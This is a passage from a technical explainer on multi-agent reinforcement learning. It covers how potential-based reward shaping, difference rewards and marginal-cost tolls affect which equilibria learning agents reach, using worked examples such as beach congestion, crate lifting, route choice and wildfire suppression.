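Babes and colleagues used these values as starting estimates. After mutual cooperation, both actions start at 30. If the partner cooperates again, cooperating is worth 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30, so its estimate doesn't change. Defecting is worth 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2, so its estimate falls. An agent whose table started at zero would find that defecting yields 4 and cooperating only 3, and would have to learn the later consequences from experience.

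The experiment paired a shaped Q-learner with an ordinary one for 40,000 rounds and repeated this 1,000 times. These are the shaped learner's average rewards over the last 5,000 rounds, with those of an unshaped learner facing the same opponent:

| Learner | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped | 2.253 | 2.786 | 2.811 |
| Unshaped | 1.507 | 2.781 | 2.923 |

Shaping hardly changed the typical result and slightly lowered the best ones. It helped mainly in runs where an unshaped pair would have spent much of its time defecting. The shaped learner could still exploit an opponent that always cooperated, earning 3.965 a round, the same as the unshaped learner. Tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, did better against the ordinary Q-learner, with a median of 2.930, but earned only 3 against the opponent that always cooperated.

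Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that suitable starting estimates can lead Q-learners from always defecting to Pavlov. In their model, both players use the same table and begin by defecting in every state. With the payoffs above and γ = 0.9, their main conditions are that the estimate for cooperating starts between 10 and about 19.5 after mutual defection, and between about 19.5 and 30 after mutual cooperation. These bounds are the values of defecting forever (10), alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation (about 19.5), and cooperating forever (30).

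By Wiewiora's equivalence, this result also applies to shaping. If the players start in every state with estimates of 10 for defecting and 9 for cooperating, and never explore, they will defect forever. The designer can change this by giving mutual defection a potential of 5, mutual cooperation 15 and the other two states zero. This has the same effect as raising the initial estimates to 15 for defecting and 14 for cooperating after mutual defection, and to 25 and 24 after mutual cooperation. The estimates for cooperating now meet the conditions. The players defect at first, but the estimate for defecting falls from 15 towards 10, and when it drops below 14, they both cooperate. After mutual cooperation they initially prefer to defect, but this returns them to mutual defection, whose low value soon brings the estimate for defecting below 24. From then on, they keep cooperating.

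Bertrand and colleagues also proved that players who explore reach a cooperative policy with high probability if the exploration and learning rates are low enough. In their simulations, no pair learned to cooperate when the exploration rate was 20 per cent. The proof depends on the shared table and does not cover players who learn separately. The "better" equilibrium may also benefit only the learners. Sellers who cooperate when setting prices, for example, are colluding at their customers' expense.

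### When shaping can lead to a better equilibrium

Shaping can lead agents to a better equilibrium only if the game has one. The beach with local rewards has none, so shaping cannot make the best arrangement last. In the prisoner's dilemma, a small change in payoffs can remove the better equilibrium. If a lone defector earned 5 instead of 4, defecting once against a Pavlov player would be worth 5 + 0.9 × 28 = 30.2, slightly more than the 30 from continued cooperation, so Pavlov would no longer be an equilibrium. Babes and colleagues point out that the players would then need to remember two rounds to sustain cooperation.

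The potential must also favour the steps that lead to the better equilibrium. A potential that ranks the states correctly may still fail to do this if its values poorly match the base reward and the learner's starting estimates. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) analyse the first update an agent makes. If all its estimates start at Q₀, the update raises the estimate for an action only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀.

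For example, suppose each step has a reward of −1, the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.95, and the potentials lie between 0 and 1. The shaping reward can then be at most 0.95, so even the best step has a negative total reward and looks worse than an untried action. The agent will try other actions before returning to the right one. Subtracting 20 from the potential of every non-final state corrects this by adding (0.95 − 1) × (−20) = 1 to the reward for each step between such states, which cancels the −1. The potential still ranks those states in the same order.

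Müller and Kudenko tested these offsets in a grid where the potential was based on the exact distance to the goal. When only the goal had a reward, agents found the shortest route within 250,000 steps only if the offset matched their starting estimates. When each step gave a reward of -1, again only the matching offset led to the shortest route, and some runs with it failed. The large negative potentials gave the agent a reward of about 20 for reaching any final state, including one where the episode had timed out. Some agents kept returning to such a state instead of finding the goal.

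Scaling up the potential doesn't solve the problem. If the goal has a reward of 1, other steps have none and the estimates start at zero, the potentials must stay between 0 and 1 to make the final step look attractive and other endings unattractive. Discounting also means that a small increase in potential may not earn a positive shaping reward. With γ = 0.9, an agent leaving a state with a potential of 100 receives one only if the next state's potential is at least 11.2 higher.

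These experiments involved single agents, for which a poor offset mainly slows learning. In a game, it could also affect which equilibrium the agents reach. If two robots start with low estimates and happen to meet first at the light crate, the reward of 5 will exceed those estimates and they will tend to return there. With starting estimates of 20, the same reward would fall short, and they would go on to try the heavy crate. Even a potential that gives every non-final state the same score can therefore influence the outcome.

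Finally, the influence of shaping must last until the other agents have adapted. Babes and colleagues found that their method was sensitive to learning rates. In their main experiment, the opponent learned twice as fast as the shaped agent. If the opponent learned too slowly, the shaped agent adapted to it first and lost the advantage of shaping. A designer who controls all the agents can shape every one of them, so that none depends on the others adapting first. Otherwise, a potential that changes during learning can renew the influence.

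### What convergence proofs guarantee

Some independent learners are certain to get close to an equilibrium, although not necessarily a good one. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, studied agents that each adjust their policy along the gradient of their own return. In a Markov potential game, this gradient equals the gradient of the game potential with respect to that agent's policy. When all the agents update at once, they therefore jointly climb the game potential, even though each considers only its own return. With small enough steps, they reach a point where the potential stops rising, and every such point is a Nash equilibrium.

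The agents may reach only a local peak of the game potential. Leonardos and colleagues state that agents reach one of its stationary points, not necessarily its maximum. Even the maximum might be poor for the group, as in the beach problem with local rewards.

The closer the agents must get to equilibrium, the more updates they may need. Leonardos and colleagues' bound on the number of updates needed to reach an ε-equilibrium grows as 1/ε² with exact gradients and 1/ε⁶ when the agents estimate them from experience. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 4 and 64, respectively. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that a different update rule, natural policy gradient, eventually converges, and this rule was also faster in its experiments. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun,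 Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with exact evaluation and some further assumptions, the number of updates for this rule grows only as 1/ε.

Xiong and Singh (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication constraints*, reduced the experience needed in one-shot potential games to the order of 1/ε^(11/4), using agents that occasionally share data. For cooperative games with several steps, their method finds a joint policy that no agent can improve much by changing only its own part. Both robots choosing the light crate would qualify.

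The step sizes in these proofs can be far smaller than those used in practice. Leonardos and colleagues tested eight agents choosing among four facilities, with a penalty if more than half chose the same one. The agents reached the same equilibrium in every run when the step size was about 10,000 times larger than the theorem allows. They did not converge consistently when it was another ten times larger.

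Potential-based shaping does not change the exact gradients, so it cannot influence agents that follow those gradients from a given starting policy. It does influence Q-learners, and gradient learners that work from estimates, because the later deductions take time to show up in their estimates. The convergence proofs for exact gradients therefore do not apply to the agents in Devlin and Kudenko's experiments and do not predict which equilibrium a shaped group will reach.

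Preserving the equilibria does not ensure that agents settle on one. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) replaced the agents' rewards with ones learned by ranking whole trajectories, and proved that this leaves the equilibria unchanged under certain conditions. In their route-finding experiments, agents that explored too little sometimes fell into repeating cycles, which the learned reward then reinforced. More exploration reduced the problem.

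Another way to influence which equilibrium agents learn is to change the learning rule. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) added a correction to ordinary policy gradient so that each agent accounts for how its policy will affect what the others learn. They tested it on the stag hunt, a game in which cooperation gives the highest reward but is risky because the other player may not cooperate. Ordinary policy gradient led to cooperation from 27.0 per cent of the starting policies tested, and the corrected rule did so from 42.6 per cent. Unlike potential-based shaping, the correction can shift where learning stops away from the original equilibrium. They therefore phase it out once the agents are close enough to the preferred equilibrium for ordinary policy gradient to reach it.

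## Rewarding each agent for its own effect on congestion

Potential-based shaping cannot change what an agent gains by moving alone. On the beach with 100 agents and six sections of capacity 6, an agent with local rewards gains almost 2.18 by leaving the crowd of 70 for a section already at capacity. Shaping can delay the discovery of this gain, but an agent that keeps trying other sections will eventually find it and leave. A designer who wants the best allocation to last must therefore change the base reward.

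The global reward G makes the best allocation stable, but each agent's effect on G is hard to detect among the effects of all the others. The difference reward (D) isolates that effect:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z without i)

Here z describes what all the agents are doing. The second term, the counterfactual, is the global reward of the same system with only agent i removed. Rădulescu and colleagues describe two aims behind this design. The first is factoredness, which means that whatever raises the agent's reward also raises G. The second is learnability, which means that other agents have little influence on the agent's reward.

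### The difference reward on the beach

An agent affects only the section it is on. Every other section contributes the same amount to both terms and cancels, so for an agent on a section with x agents, Devlin and colleagues obtain

D = x·exp(−x/ψ) − (x − 1)·exp(−(x − 1)/ψ)

Each agent's reward is the value of its section minus the value that section would have with one agent fewer. To compute it, the agent needs only the load, capacity and formula for its own section, which is no more than it needs for the local reward.

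In the best allocation, with five sections of 6 agents and a crowd of 70, D takes these values:

| Where the agent is now | D if it stays | D if it joins the crowd | D if it moves to a (different) full section |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the crowd of 70 | −0.0001 | – | −0.027 |
| On a full section of 6 | 0.034 | −0.0001 | −0.027 |

Staying is best in both rows, so the allocation is stable. An agent in the crowd still has a local reward near zero, but if it moved to a full section, it would receive a penalty of 0.027, the amount by which its arrival would lower that section's value, instead of the local reward of 2.18.

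At the near-even split, where selfish agents settle, D is about −0.11 on a section with 17 agents and −0.12 on a section with 16, so each agent's presence lowers G. As under G, an agent gains 0.008 by moving from one section of 17 to another, and a crowd begins to form.

On this beach, the best allocation is the only pure equilibrium under D, apart from which section is crowded and which agents go where. The thirteenth agent on a section does more harm than any other, and each later one does less than the one before. If two sections each held more than 12 agents, an agent on the smaller one would therefore do better on the larger. At least one section must hold more than 12, because six sections of 12 hold only 72 agents. So exactly one section does, and it holds at least 40. Another arrival there lowers the section's value by less than 0.007, so agents leave any other section with more than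 6 for the crowded one. Agents on the crowded section move to any section with fewer than 6.

D is also much less noisy than G. While all 100 agents choose at random, the D an agent receives for a given section has a standard deviation of about 0.024, compared with 0.16 for G. To reduce the noise to 0.004, half of a 0.008 gain, the agent would have to average about 1,600 rounds of G but only 36 of D.

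A small mistake in the formula can undo these benefits. Rădulescu and colleagues found that Malialis and colleagues had printed the second term with x in front of the exponential instead of x − 1. With a capacity of 6, the printed formula equals −0.18 times the value of the section, so it penalises agents most on the best sections. Malialis and colleagues reported that agents using D levelled off at a global reward of about 8 on this beach, whereas Rădulescu and colleagues, using the correct formula, found D among the best methods they tried. The error would explain the difference if the earlier program also contained it.

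In the traffic lane problem, D is zero for every car in a lane within its capacity, because removing the car would not change the lane's value. If 34 cars use a lane with a capacity of 33 and a weight of 10, each receives about −0.11. D therefore gives drivers a reason to leave congested lanes but no reason to prefer one uncongested lane to another. Devlin and colleagues advise that D works best when the global reward changes gradually everywhere, as it does in the beach problem but not in the lane problem.

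### Why D and G have the same equilibria in a single choice

Suppose that each agent makes one choice and all of them choose at the same time. If agent i switches from action a to action b while the others keep theirs, the counterfactual does not change, because agent i is absent from it. The agent's gain is therefore

Dᵢ(b) − Dᵢ(a) = G(b) − G(a)

An agent that switches actions gains the same amount under D as under G, so the two rewards have the same best responses and Nash equilibria.

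The equation also shows that G is a game potential for the game in which every agent receives D. Leonardos and colleagues give a general form for potential games, in which an agent's payoff is the game potential plus a term that its own policy cannot affect. D has this form, with the negative of the counterfactual as that term. With local rewards, the beach's game potential is Rosenthal's P, which is higher at the near-even split than at the best allocation. If agents receive D instead and switch one at a time, only when switching raises their own D, every switch raises G.

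The agents may still stop at a poor equilibrium, since D inherits all the equilibria of G. In the crate game, let G be the reward that each robot receives. One robot alone can lift nothing, so the counterfactual is always 0 and D equals G. Both robots choosing the light crate therefore remains an equilibrium, and D makes it no easier to escape. If a crate needed three robots and only two had come, removing either would change nothing, so neither would receive credit. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes a remedy called D++, which adds imaginary copies of an agent and measures how much the team's score would change.

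### When other agents react

Over several steps, the counterfactual may depend on what the agent did earlier. Suppose an agent's reward at each step is D, computed by removing that agent from the current state. The calculation leaves the other agents where they are, but they may be there because of something the removed agent did.

For example, suppose that crate A is worth 12 if two robots lift it and 10 if one does, while crate B is worth 11 if two robots lift it and nothing if one does. Robot 1 goes to a crate first. Robot 2 sees where it went and follows, which is best for the team. The team gets 12 instead of 10 if robot 1 is at A, and 11 instead of 10 if it is at B.

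| Robot 1's choice | G | G without robot 1 | D for robot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate A | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Crate B | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Under G, robot 1 should go to crate A. Under D, it should go to crate B, because robot 2 then follows it to a crate that robot 2 cannot lift alone. "Go to A" and "follow" therefore form an equilibrium only under G, while "go to B" and "follow" form one only under D. The equilibria would not differ in this way if both robots chose at the same time. With robot 2 at crate A, robot 1 would then receive 12 − 10 = 2 under D for joining it and 10 − 10 = 0 for going to B.

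Devlin and colleagues warned in 2014 that D must change the equilibria in some problem. They relied on the proof, which Lu and colleagues extended to games, that potential-based rewards are the only additional rewards that are safe in every problem. D adds the negative of the counterfactual to G, and this additional reward is not potential-based. However, the proof works by fixing the additional reward and then choosing a base reward that causes trouble. A designer using D cannot choose the two separately, because both come from G. The warning is correct, as the crates example shows, but it does not follow from that proof alone and does not apply to one-shot games.

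D keeps the equilibria of G over several steps if nothing agent i does can influence the other agents' movements. This holds on Devlin and colleagues' beach, where each agent senses only its own section. As long as the others keep their policies, they walk the same paths wherever agent i goes. If they could see how full each section was, they might react to it, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Leonardos and colleagues show more generally that a game can have a game potential in every state and still lack one over several steps. This cannot happen if, for example, the agents' actions do not affect how the state changes.

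A designer can restore the guarantee by rerunning the whole episode without the agent. If robot 2 were alone from the start, it would lift crate A for 10, whatever robot 1 might have done. Robot 1's reward would then be 2 for crate A and 1 for crate B, which ranks the crates in the same order as G. The method for teams of language models in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also requires that the counterfactual not depend on the removed agent's action.

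The same difficulty affects a version of D that leaves the agent in place. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) compare the reward for an agent's action with the average reward over all the actions it might have taken, weighted by their probabilities. They argue that this changes the noise in the policy gradient but not its expected value. The argument works for a single step, but over several steps their proof treats later states as though the agent's present action had no effect on them. Suppose an agent can open a gate on the first step, and an open gate gives the team a reward of 10 on the second step whatever the agent does then. On the second step, the reward and the average are both 10, so the agent receives no credit for opening the gate.

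### Tolls equal to marginal cost

Economists have studied a close relative of D since the early twentieth century: a road toll equal to the delay that a driver causes to others. If a road takes ℓ(x) minutes when x drivers use it, *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) gives this marginal-cost toll as

(x − 1)·[ℓ(x) − ℓ(x − 1)]

This is the number of other drivers on the road times the extra minutes that each of them loses. Now let G be minus the total travel time. A road with x drivers contributes −xℓ(x), so D for one of them is

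D = −xℓ(x) + (x − 1)ℓ(x − 1) = −ℓ(x) − (x − 1)·[ℓ(x) − ℓ(x − 1)]

D is therefore −(the driver's own travel time + the toll). If a road takes one minute for each driver on it and has 10 drivers, each driver spends 10 minutes on it and delays the nine others by a minute each, so D is −(10 + 9) = −19.

The beach has the same structure if visitors share each section's value equally. An agent that joins a full section would receive a seventh of 2.180, or 0.311. Each of the six agents already there would lose 0.056, so the toll would be 0.339. Its share minus the toll is −0.027, as before.

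Tolls can also solve Pigou's example, which shaping cannot do. On the second road, which takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, an additional driver delays the others by x hours in total. With a toll of x, the travel time and toll on that road add up to 2x, so drivers use it only until x reaches ½. The average travel time then falls from an hour to the optimal three quarters of an hour.

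This success depends on treating traffic as a continuous flow, in which each driver is negligible. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, studied games with a finite number of drivers. With marginal-cost tolls, the optimum is always an equilibrium, but it may not be the only one. For linear travel times, total travel time in the worst equilibrium can be 3 times the optimum, compared with 2.5 times without tolls. For cubic travel times, the ratio is 57.36 with the tolls and 41.54 without. Among tolls that use only information about the road they apply to, the best ones lower the worst-case ratio for linear travel times to 2.012.

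These bounds also apply to D when G is minus total travel time, because D then creates the same incentives as marginal-cost tolls. Making the optimum stable can leave other equilibria that are worse than any selfish one. But the bounds describe the worst possible network, and the typical case may be much better. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) reports a result by Meir and Parkes that equilibria under marginal tolls are close to optimal when there are many players. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* finds that the worst-case ratio also falls if every driver at the equilibrium would be clearly worse off switching. If bad equilibria remain, a designer can add a shaping potential to D to steer the agents away from them.

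Drivers differ in how much they will pay to save a minute, so a real toll that deters one may not deter another. Software agents avoid this problem because their designer writes the reward and can give every agent the same trade-off between time and tolls.

### Gradient noise in a one-step congestion game

Yang and Liu (2026) measured how quickly a shared reward becomes too noisy to learn from in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. In their test game, each of N agents places one unit of demand on one of N resources. Resource n has a capacity cₙ between 0.5 and 1.5, and every agent receives the same reward:

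G = −Σₙ xₙ²/cₙ

The game is simple enough to calculate the exact policy gradient, the direction in which an agent should adjust its action probabilities. Yang and Liu gave the agents fixed random policies, sampled 4,000 joint actions and measured how much each agent's estimated gradient differed from the exact one. They repeated this for five random draws of capacities and policies.

With the shared reward, the variance of the estimate rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, a 640-fold increase for 300 times as many agents, even with the average reward subtracted. Yang and Liu's alternative signal compares the load on the agent's chosen resource with a target load proportional to that resource's capacity. Its variance levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onwards.

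They did not measure D, but it is easy to work out for this game. Removing an agent from a resource with load x changes only that resource's term, so

D = −x²/c + (x − 1)²/c = −(2x − 1)/c

D depends on the load on a single resource, and the average load on any resource stayed below 2.1 in all the measured games, so the variance of an estimate based on D would not keep growing with N either. Because the agents choose only once, D would also leave the expected gradient of G unchanged, whereas the target-load signal has a different gradient and needs separate assumptions about the target.

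This does not show that D removes the noise in every problem. Yang and Liu say its variance depends on the problem, because the effects of other agents persist in D when the reward does not separate into parts. Even on the beach, where the reward does separate, the load on each section fluctuates more as agents are added if the number of sections stays at six. Noise in the game was also measured only at fixed policies, so the result does not show where learning would end.

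### The cost and error of counterfactuals

Where G has no convenient formula, the designer must simulate or learn the counterfactual. Simulation normally takes an extra run for each agent, and the simulator must be able to return to an earlier moment. A learned model avoids these runs, but D is a small difference between two large numbers. In the best allocation on the beach, G is 11.04, and an agent's decision to stay in the crowd depends on a difference of 0.027. A model that predicted G to within 1 per cent could be wrong by 0.11, about four times that difference.

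Moghaddasi tested both approaches in a simulated wildfire on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fought the fire, and the score measured how long cells burned, so lower was better. To compute D, the program replayed each step without the agent's firefighting action. Other agents received the shared team reward, a local reward for working next to the fire, or credit from a critic, a neural network trained to predict the team's return for each possible action. Moghaddasi trained eight teams with each signal and tested them on 30 new fires:

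| Reward signal | Burn score |
|---|---|
| D from replay | 20.9% |
| Local reward | 24.7% |
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
| Learned credit | 27.0% |

D beat each of the other signals in all eight pairs of runs with the same random seed, even though it counted only the burning that an action prevented in the same step. An agent therefore earned nothing for clearing a strip of ground that stopped the fire later.

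The learned credit failed even though the critics seemed accurate. Four of them explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in the team's return, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 16 times larger than the credit measured by replaying those actions to the end of the fire. More replays made the measurement less noisy and raised the factor to between 20 and 42. The critics also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for crews, bulldozers and aircraft. Half of the teams trained on learned credit had policies that could no longer change, which may explain part of the poor score. However, the learned credit still did worse than the shared reward after Moghaddasi removed the limit that caused this.

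Replay in a random environment must use the same random events in both runs, or the difference between them will mostly reflect luck. When Moghaddasi let the fire spread independently in the two runs, the variance of the measured credit was 934 times larger. Nearly half of the values were negative, although fighting the fire could never increase the burning.

### Self-driving cars that count the delay they cause

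*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar reward to route choice in a traffic simulator. Each car's reward combined its own travel time with its effect on the other drivers, computed by rerunning the day without that car. The reward would be D if the two parts had equal weight and the second were the total delay in seconds. Psarou and colleagues instead passed each driver's delay through a function that flattens out at 1, so a delay of 21 seconds counted only slightly more than one of 1.2 seconds. In their main experiment, they gave the effect on others a weight of 200.

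That experiment used a small network with two routes. The shorter route had to give way where the two met. Twenty-two simulated human drivers first spent 200 days learning their routes, and all of them settled on the shorter one. Ten of them then switched to self-driving cars, which started learning from scratch with one of three algorithms, while the remaining humans kept to their route. These are the average travel times after training, in the version where the same choices always led to the same traffic:

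| Reward for the self-driving cars | Self-driving cars | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Own travel time only | 62.0–65.7 s | 64.4–70.3 s |
| Plus effect on other self-driving cars | 56.8–57.9 s | 50.9–51.9 s |
| Plus effect on all drivers | 57.7–59.2 s | 51.1–51.7 s |

The ranges cover the three algorithms, and the results were similar when the traffic varied at random. Everybody gained, but the network was designed so that the selfish equilibrium was also the best outcome for the system. The selfish cars had therefore failed to reach that equilibrium in the time available, rather than getting stuck in a bad one, and the additional reward helped them learn it.

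Psarou and colleagues say that their reward preserves the equilibria. They checked all 1,024 combinations of routes for the ten cars and found the same single equilibrium for every positive weight they tested, up to 100. But their general proof assumes that any change of route that helps the driver also helps the other drivers. This assumption fails in Pigou's example, where a driver who switches to the second road saves time but delays everyone already on it. In such a network, a reward of this kind is useful because it changes the equilibrium.

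Another experiment used the road network of Saint-Arnoult, where the selfish equilibrium and the best outcome differ. Ten of 111 vehicles were self-driving, each vehicle had three possible routes, and the weight on other drivers was 0.3. After 300 days of learning, total travel time was 27,489 seconds when the self-driving cars' reward included their effect on everyone, 27,494 when it was selfish, and 27,495 when it included only their effect on one another. The 5-second saving over the selfish reward is about 0.02 per cent, and is smaller than the selfish result's standard deviation of 15.6 seconds. Six of the ten cars had shorter journeys with the reward that included everyone, but one car, whose time fell from 400 to 393 seconds, accounted for most of the group's saving.

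Only ten of the 111 vehicles were learning, and only for a short time, so the experiment was very unlikely to show a large effect. A larger experiment would take much more computation, because every new combination of routes requires an additional simulation for each self-driving car. In the two-route network, covering all 1,024 combinations for ten cars would take 10,240 additional runs.

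## The beach experiments with shaped rewards

The difference reward, D, makes the best arrangement on the beach stable, but agents still have to find it by trial and error. A shaping potential might help them find it sooner, and a designer can add one to D as easily as to the global reward, G. Devlin and colleagues tested this in 2014 and also tried using the counterfactual from D as a shaping potential for G, so that the designer would not have to write one by hand.

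The study also tested potential-based shaping at a larger scale. According to the paper, the largest earlier application had five agents learning at once, and it was unclear whether shaping would still make a difference with many more.

### One choice or five moves

The experiments used 100 Q-learners on a beach with five sections, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, each with a capacity of 7. Half the agents started at a hotel on section 2 and the other half at a hotel on section 4. Each agent sensed only which section it was on, and could stay there or move to a neighbouring section.

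In the one-step version, each agent makes one such choice, with γ = 0.9. In the five-step version, each agent makes five, with γ = 1, and receives a reward after each. (A two-objective beach in *MOMAland* (2024), a public collection of test problems, gives rewards only on the last step.) In both versions, each agent then makes an extra move to an absorbing state and loses the potential of the section it leaves.

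Devlin and colleagues averaged the results over 30 runs of 20,000 episodes each. All estimates started at −1. The learning rate started at 0.1 and the exploration rate at 0.05, and both shrank by 0.01 per cent after every step. In the five-step version, both rates had fallen to 0.7 per cent of their starting values by halfway through a run, so the agents did nearly all their learning early.

The best arrangement has 7 agents on each of four sections and 72 on the fifth, which gives a global reward (G) of 10.30. An even split of 20 per section gives 5.74. In the one-step version, the crowd of 72 can form only on section 3, because no other section is within reach of more than 50 agents. If every agent chooses at random, section 3 receives about 33 agents and every other section about 17. Both facts make coordination easier than on a beach where the crowd could form on any section and the agents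 start evenly spread. Random choice gives an average G of about 6.6, which is better than the even split.

### Six reward schemes

Devlin and colleagues compared six rewards. In the table, s is the state before a move, s′ is the state after it, and "without i" means that agent i has been removed.

| Scheme | Reward for the move |
|---|---|
| L | Value of the agent's own section in s′ |
| G | G(s′) |
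| D | G(s′) − G(s′ without i) |
| G with a hand-written potential | G(s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| CaP | G(s′) + γG(s′ without i) − G(s without i) |
| DRiP | G(s′) − G(s′ without i) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |

CaP ("counterfactual as potential") uses a potential that depends on where the other agents are, so the potential changes during learning and no set of starting estimates can replace it. DRiP ("difference rewards incorporating potential-based reward shaping") is D with a hand-written potential added. CaP needs no information beyond what D requires and takes about as much computation. DRiP also needs a designer who knows something about the problem.

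### A learning step with CaP

Devlin and colleagues justify CaP by arguing that it encourages agents to be in states where the others are doing well, which should make them less likely to work against each other. The one-step beach is enough to check this.

If an agent starts on section 2 and the other 99 agents end up split 17, 16, 33, 16 and 17 across the five sections, the counterfactual after the move is 6.548. Before the move, with everyone at the hotels, it is only 0.084, because two sections are badly overcrowded and the other three are empty. The shaping reward is 0.9 × 6.548 − 0.084 = 5.809.

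| Agent's choice | G | Shaping reward | Reward for the move | Return after the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | 6.425 | 5.809 | 12.234 | 6.341 |
| Section 2 | 6.419 | 5.809 | 12.228 | 6.335 |
| Section 3 | 6.516 | 5.809 | 12.325 | 6.432 |

On the last step the agent loses 6.548, or 5.893 when discounted to the time of the choice. This cancels the earlier encouragement and leaves the agent's return 0.084 below G in every row. The shaping reward before this deduction is also the same for all three choices, because the counterfactual measures how the others do without this agent and so does not depend on where it goes. The others cannot react to the agent during the episode either, because they sense only their own sections. The stated rationale therefore fails on this beach even without the final deduction.

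CaP also makes the agent's reward noisier. D subtracts the counterfactual from G, which removes most of the variation caused by other agents, but CaP adds 0.9 times the counterfactual on the step where the agent chooses. While all agents choose at random, G has a standard deviation of roughly 0.45, and CaP raises it to about 0.86. The best choice in the table is only about 0.1 better than the others. Under D, the reward for a given section varies by less than 0.02.

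The same arithmetic explains another result. Devlin and colleagues also tried D with the CaP potential and found that it typically did worse than D alone. They put this down to two signals carrying the same knowledge, which adds noise without adding information. More exactly, the potential puts back what D has taken out. With γ = 1, the reward for a move becomes

G(s′) − G(s′ without i) + G(s′ without i) − G(s without i) = G(s′) − G(s without i)

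The counterfactual for the new state has disappeared, and the agent is learning from the noisy global reward again.

Nevertheless, CaP agents did better than agents with G alone, both on the beach and in a second test on a grid. The cause is unclear. Mannion (2017), in *Knowledge-Based Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reran the beach experiments with the potential set to the value the agent's own section would have without the agent. This differs from the potential in the definition because the other sections cancel in D but not in a potential. Unlike the defined potential, this one depends on the agent's choice. In the example it is 1.63 for section 2 and 0.30 for section 3, so the reward for the move is 7.84 if the agent stays on section 2 and 6.74 if it goes to section 3. Until the agent learns about the deduction, this potential draws it away from the choice that is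 best for G.

One possible explanation is that the extra variation makes agents change sections more often, much as random potentials seem to have helped in Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 coordination game. Another is that when an agent stays at its hotel section, its choice and the final deduction use the same table entries, so the deduction can distort the choice. Neither study included a control with a random potential of the same size, which would help to distinguish a useful signal from mere disturbance.

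A potential normally works best when it estimates future reward, but CaP measures only how well the other agents are doing at the moment. In *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Ayvaz, Cheng and Hao (2023) instead built a potential from the discounted reward that the other agents would later earn without the agent.

### A learning step with DRiP

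The hand-written potential in the main experiments was what Devlin and colleagues call Overcrowd One. It gives each agent a score of 10 on one target section and zero elsewhere. Agent 20, for example, starts on section 2, and its target is section 3.

Suppose the other agents are distributed as before. If agent 20 moves to section 3, D is −0.032 and the shaping reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so it receives 8.968. With a learning rate of 0.1 and every estimate at −1, its estimate for moving right becomes

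−1 + 0.1 × [8.968 + 0.9 × (−1) − (−1)] = −0.093

If the agent had stayed on section 2, it would have received only D, which is −0.128, and its estimate for staying would have become −1.003. A single try therefore puts the recommended choice ahead by 0.91, compared with 0.01 if D were the only reward.

On the last step, agent 20 loses 10. Taking the absorbing state's value as zero, its estimate for the action it takes there falls from −1 to −1.9. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among the three actions available on section 3, so the agent must try all three before the deduction affects its estimate for the earlier choice. The apparent bonus for going to section 3 is still about 2.8 after 30 visits, and falls to 0.03 after about 160.

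By then the other agents may have followed their own recommendations. In the best arrangement, an agent on a section of 7 would lose 0.029 under D by joining the crowd, and an agent in the crowd would lose about 0.024 by moving to a section of 7. With D as the base reward, agents therefore still have a reason to stay where they are as the bonus from the potential fades. If L were the base reward instead, the agents would leave the crowd.

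The starting estimates also help explain why the same potential works better with D than with G. Under G, the first choice an agent tries earns about 6.4, which raises its estimate from −1 to about −0.35. The agent then prefers this choice to the ones it has not tried. Random exploration leads it to any particular alternative only about once in 60 episodes, so it may take a long time to find the section its potential points to. Under D, the first reward is usually slightly too low to keep the estimate at −1, so the agent soon tries something else.

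### Four hand-written potentials

Devlin and colleagues wrote three more potentials for the one-step beach to test how much the quality of the advice matters. Each of the four gives a score of 10 in some situations and zero in all others.

| Potential | When an agent's score is 10 | If everyone followed it | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcrowd One | On the section assigned to its number | 7, 7, 72, 7, 7 | 10.30 |
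| Middle | On section 3 | 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 | 0.0001 |
| Spread | On the section assigned to its number | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 5.74 |
| Overcrowd All | On any section with 8 to 13 agents | Not possible for all 100 | – |

Overcrowd One numbers the agents from 0 to 99 and assigns agents 0 to 6 to section 1, 7 to 13 to section 2, 14 to 85 to section 3, 86 to 92 to section 4, and 93 to 99 to section 5. Each agent's assigned section is within one move of its hotel. Devlin and colleagues write that this potential is "not optimal" but gives the agents a great deal of information. The arrangement it describes is in fact the best one, including the section assigned to each agent.

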